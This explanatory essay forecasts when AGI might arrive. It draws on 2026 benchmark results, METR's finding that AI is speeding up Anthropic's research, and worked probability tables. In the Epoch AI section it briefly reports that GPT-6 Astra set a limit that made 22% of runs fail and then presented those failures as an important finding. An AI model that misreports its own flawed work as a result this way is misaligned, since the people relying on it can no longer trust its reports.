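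Recent gains on some broad tests have been extremely fast. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. By the autumn, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% for the model of that name. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, notes that OpenAI used an adapter that may have helped the model keep its reasoning between steps, while the older models it was compared with ran under less favourable conditions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, later scored the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100% with an adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one. It has cautioned that a perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

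The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It tests AI on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best AI scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which is still less than half. The ratio of successes to failures had grown about 27-fold in thirteen months.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the same model "almost" AGI, meaning that it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. "Jagged" refers to the areas where the model still falls well behind people.

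Epoch AI has examined these gaps by giving AI its own staff's work. The October version gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to writing short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that need judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Epoch AI's staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work from the 11 tasks. But they had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

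In a November retest that included newer models, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. This 17-point gap is direct evidence that benchmark scores only partly carry over to real work.

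Two other results show how much AI models still can't do. The best model in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) scored 12% on difficult work in 11 valuable fields, including law, biology and chip design. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot, and the most successful, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Neither figure shows how many years of progress remain, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to almost 100% within a year.

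Partial scores can also make progress toward usable work look steadier than it is. Suppose a piece of work has to meet 20 requirements, and an AI meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 82%, only 2% of its work meets all 20. At 95% the share is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Employers might therefore see little usable work for years and then suddenly a lot. Real errors tend to cluster, which would make the change more gradual.

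### AI that speeds up AI research

Past rates could also mislead because AI may be doing part of the research. Superconductors do not help researchers find better superconductors, and conjectures do not prove one another. If AI shortens the search for better AI, a rate from past technologies, or from AI's own past, will be too low. Such feedback has some precedent, since engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, and clock speeds stalled anyway. But those computers did not suggest ideas or run experiments by themselves.

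Sarma and colleagues think the best early sign of rapid gains is how much AI accelerates AI research. They suggest that forecasters should revise the assumptions behind late dates once AI substantially automates more than half of this research.

The best evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks with internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. Their estimate of its size is much less firm, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how they analyse the benchmarks, and dropping to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Most of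 the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that even a doubling of the pace of AI progress implies that AI makes researchers much more than twice as productive. Progress comes from better software and more computing power. If each normally contributes half and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Improving software takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, the researchers' work must become nine times as fast (three squared). Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

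The next table repeats the first two steps for METR's other estimates. These are new calculations, which assume that AI caused the whole speed-up and that software normally accounts for half of progress.

| Speed-up of all progress | Speed-up of software | Implied speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
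| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

So the same assessment is consistent with AI being a modest aid or doing most of the work. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues for caution about the higher figures because faster coding helps only until other work becomes the bottleneck, though some colleagues disagree with him. If half of a researcher's time goes on tasks that AI cannot speed up, even instant coding can at most double their output.

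The date of AGI depends most on whether the speed-up compounds. Suppose AGI is 30 years away at the old pace. It would take 15 years if the pace stayed at twice the old one, but only about three and a half if the pace started there and doubled every year. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The public therefore can't examine the evidence on whether the speed-up will compound.

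Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed it and could state its own main conclusions freely. METR also published a table showing which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers.

The record of the preceding months suggests that Anthropic understated its progress in public rather than exaggerating it. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated that one indicator in that version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*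 (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. The result surprised many forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

### Combining the classes

A forecaster who cannot decide which evidence applies to AGI can give each kind a weight. The next example puts illustrative weights on three yearly hazard rates. The lowest, 1/300, is Davidson's preferred starting value. The middle rate, 1/30, implies a median wait of about twenty years, close to what surveys of researchers suggest. The highest, 1/5, implies a median wait of about three years and suits someone who expects time horizons to keep growing and AI research to keep speeding up.

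| Yearly chance | Weight | Chance within ten years | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 50% | 3.3% | 1.6 points |
| 1/30 | 30% | 28.8% | 8.6 points |
| 1/5 | 20% | 89.3% | 17.9 points |
| Combined | 100% | | 28% |

Almost two thirds of the result comes from the fastest class, which has only a fifth of the weight. The slowest class has half the weight but contributes about a seventeenth of the result, so changing its rate from 1/300 to 1/1000 would hardly matter. Over ten years, the exact rate for ambitious technologies therefore matters much less than whether the fast class gets 5% or 20% of the weight.

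| Weight on 1/300, 1/30 and 1/5 | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|
| 90%, 9%, 1% | 6% |
| 70%, 25%, 5% | 14% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 28% |
| One third each | 40% |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 54% |

Averaging the three rates before calculating the chance over several years is a mistake. Their weighted average, 5.2% a year, is right for the first year, but holding it constant gives 41% over ten years, which is too high. The combined annual chance has to fall over time because each year without AGI counts most heavily against the fastest class. If AGI has not arrived after five years, the weights of 50%, 30% and 20% become 61%, 31% and 8%, and the chance of AGI in the following ten years is 18%.

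News about AI should also change the weights. Suppose a forecaster thinks METR's findings were three times as likely if the fast class is right as if either of the others is. The weight on that class then rises from 20% to 43%, and the ten-year chance rises from 28% to 46%. A forecaster who already considered those findings when setting the weights should not adjust for them again.

The combined forecast is extremely wide. Counting from the end of 2026, the cumulative probability reaches 10% in early 2029, 50% in about 2070 and 90% only in the early 2500s. A single year is a poor summary of such a distribution, because a median of 2070 may sound reassuring even though the same forecast gives a 28% chance within ten years.

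People usually justify a forecast this broad by pointing to persistent disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. A forecaster with a narrow range has to believe that nearly all equally well-informed people are wrong. Many of those people, including Lifland, have wide ranges.

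A forecast spread evenly over five centuries would never be badly wrong, but it would be too wide to help anyone. A wide range also doesn't justify planning around whichever date is most convenient. With the original weights, AGI has a 19% chance of arriving within five years, which is high enough to justify preparing now. A research programme that needs five years to produce results would still have an 81% chance of finishing before AGI arrives.
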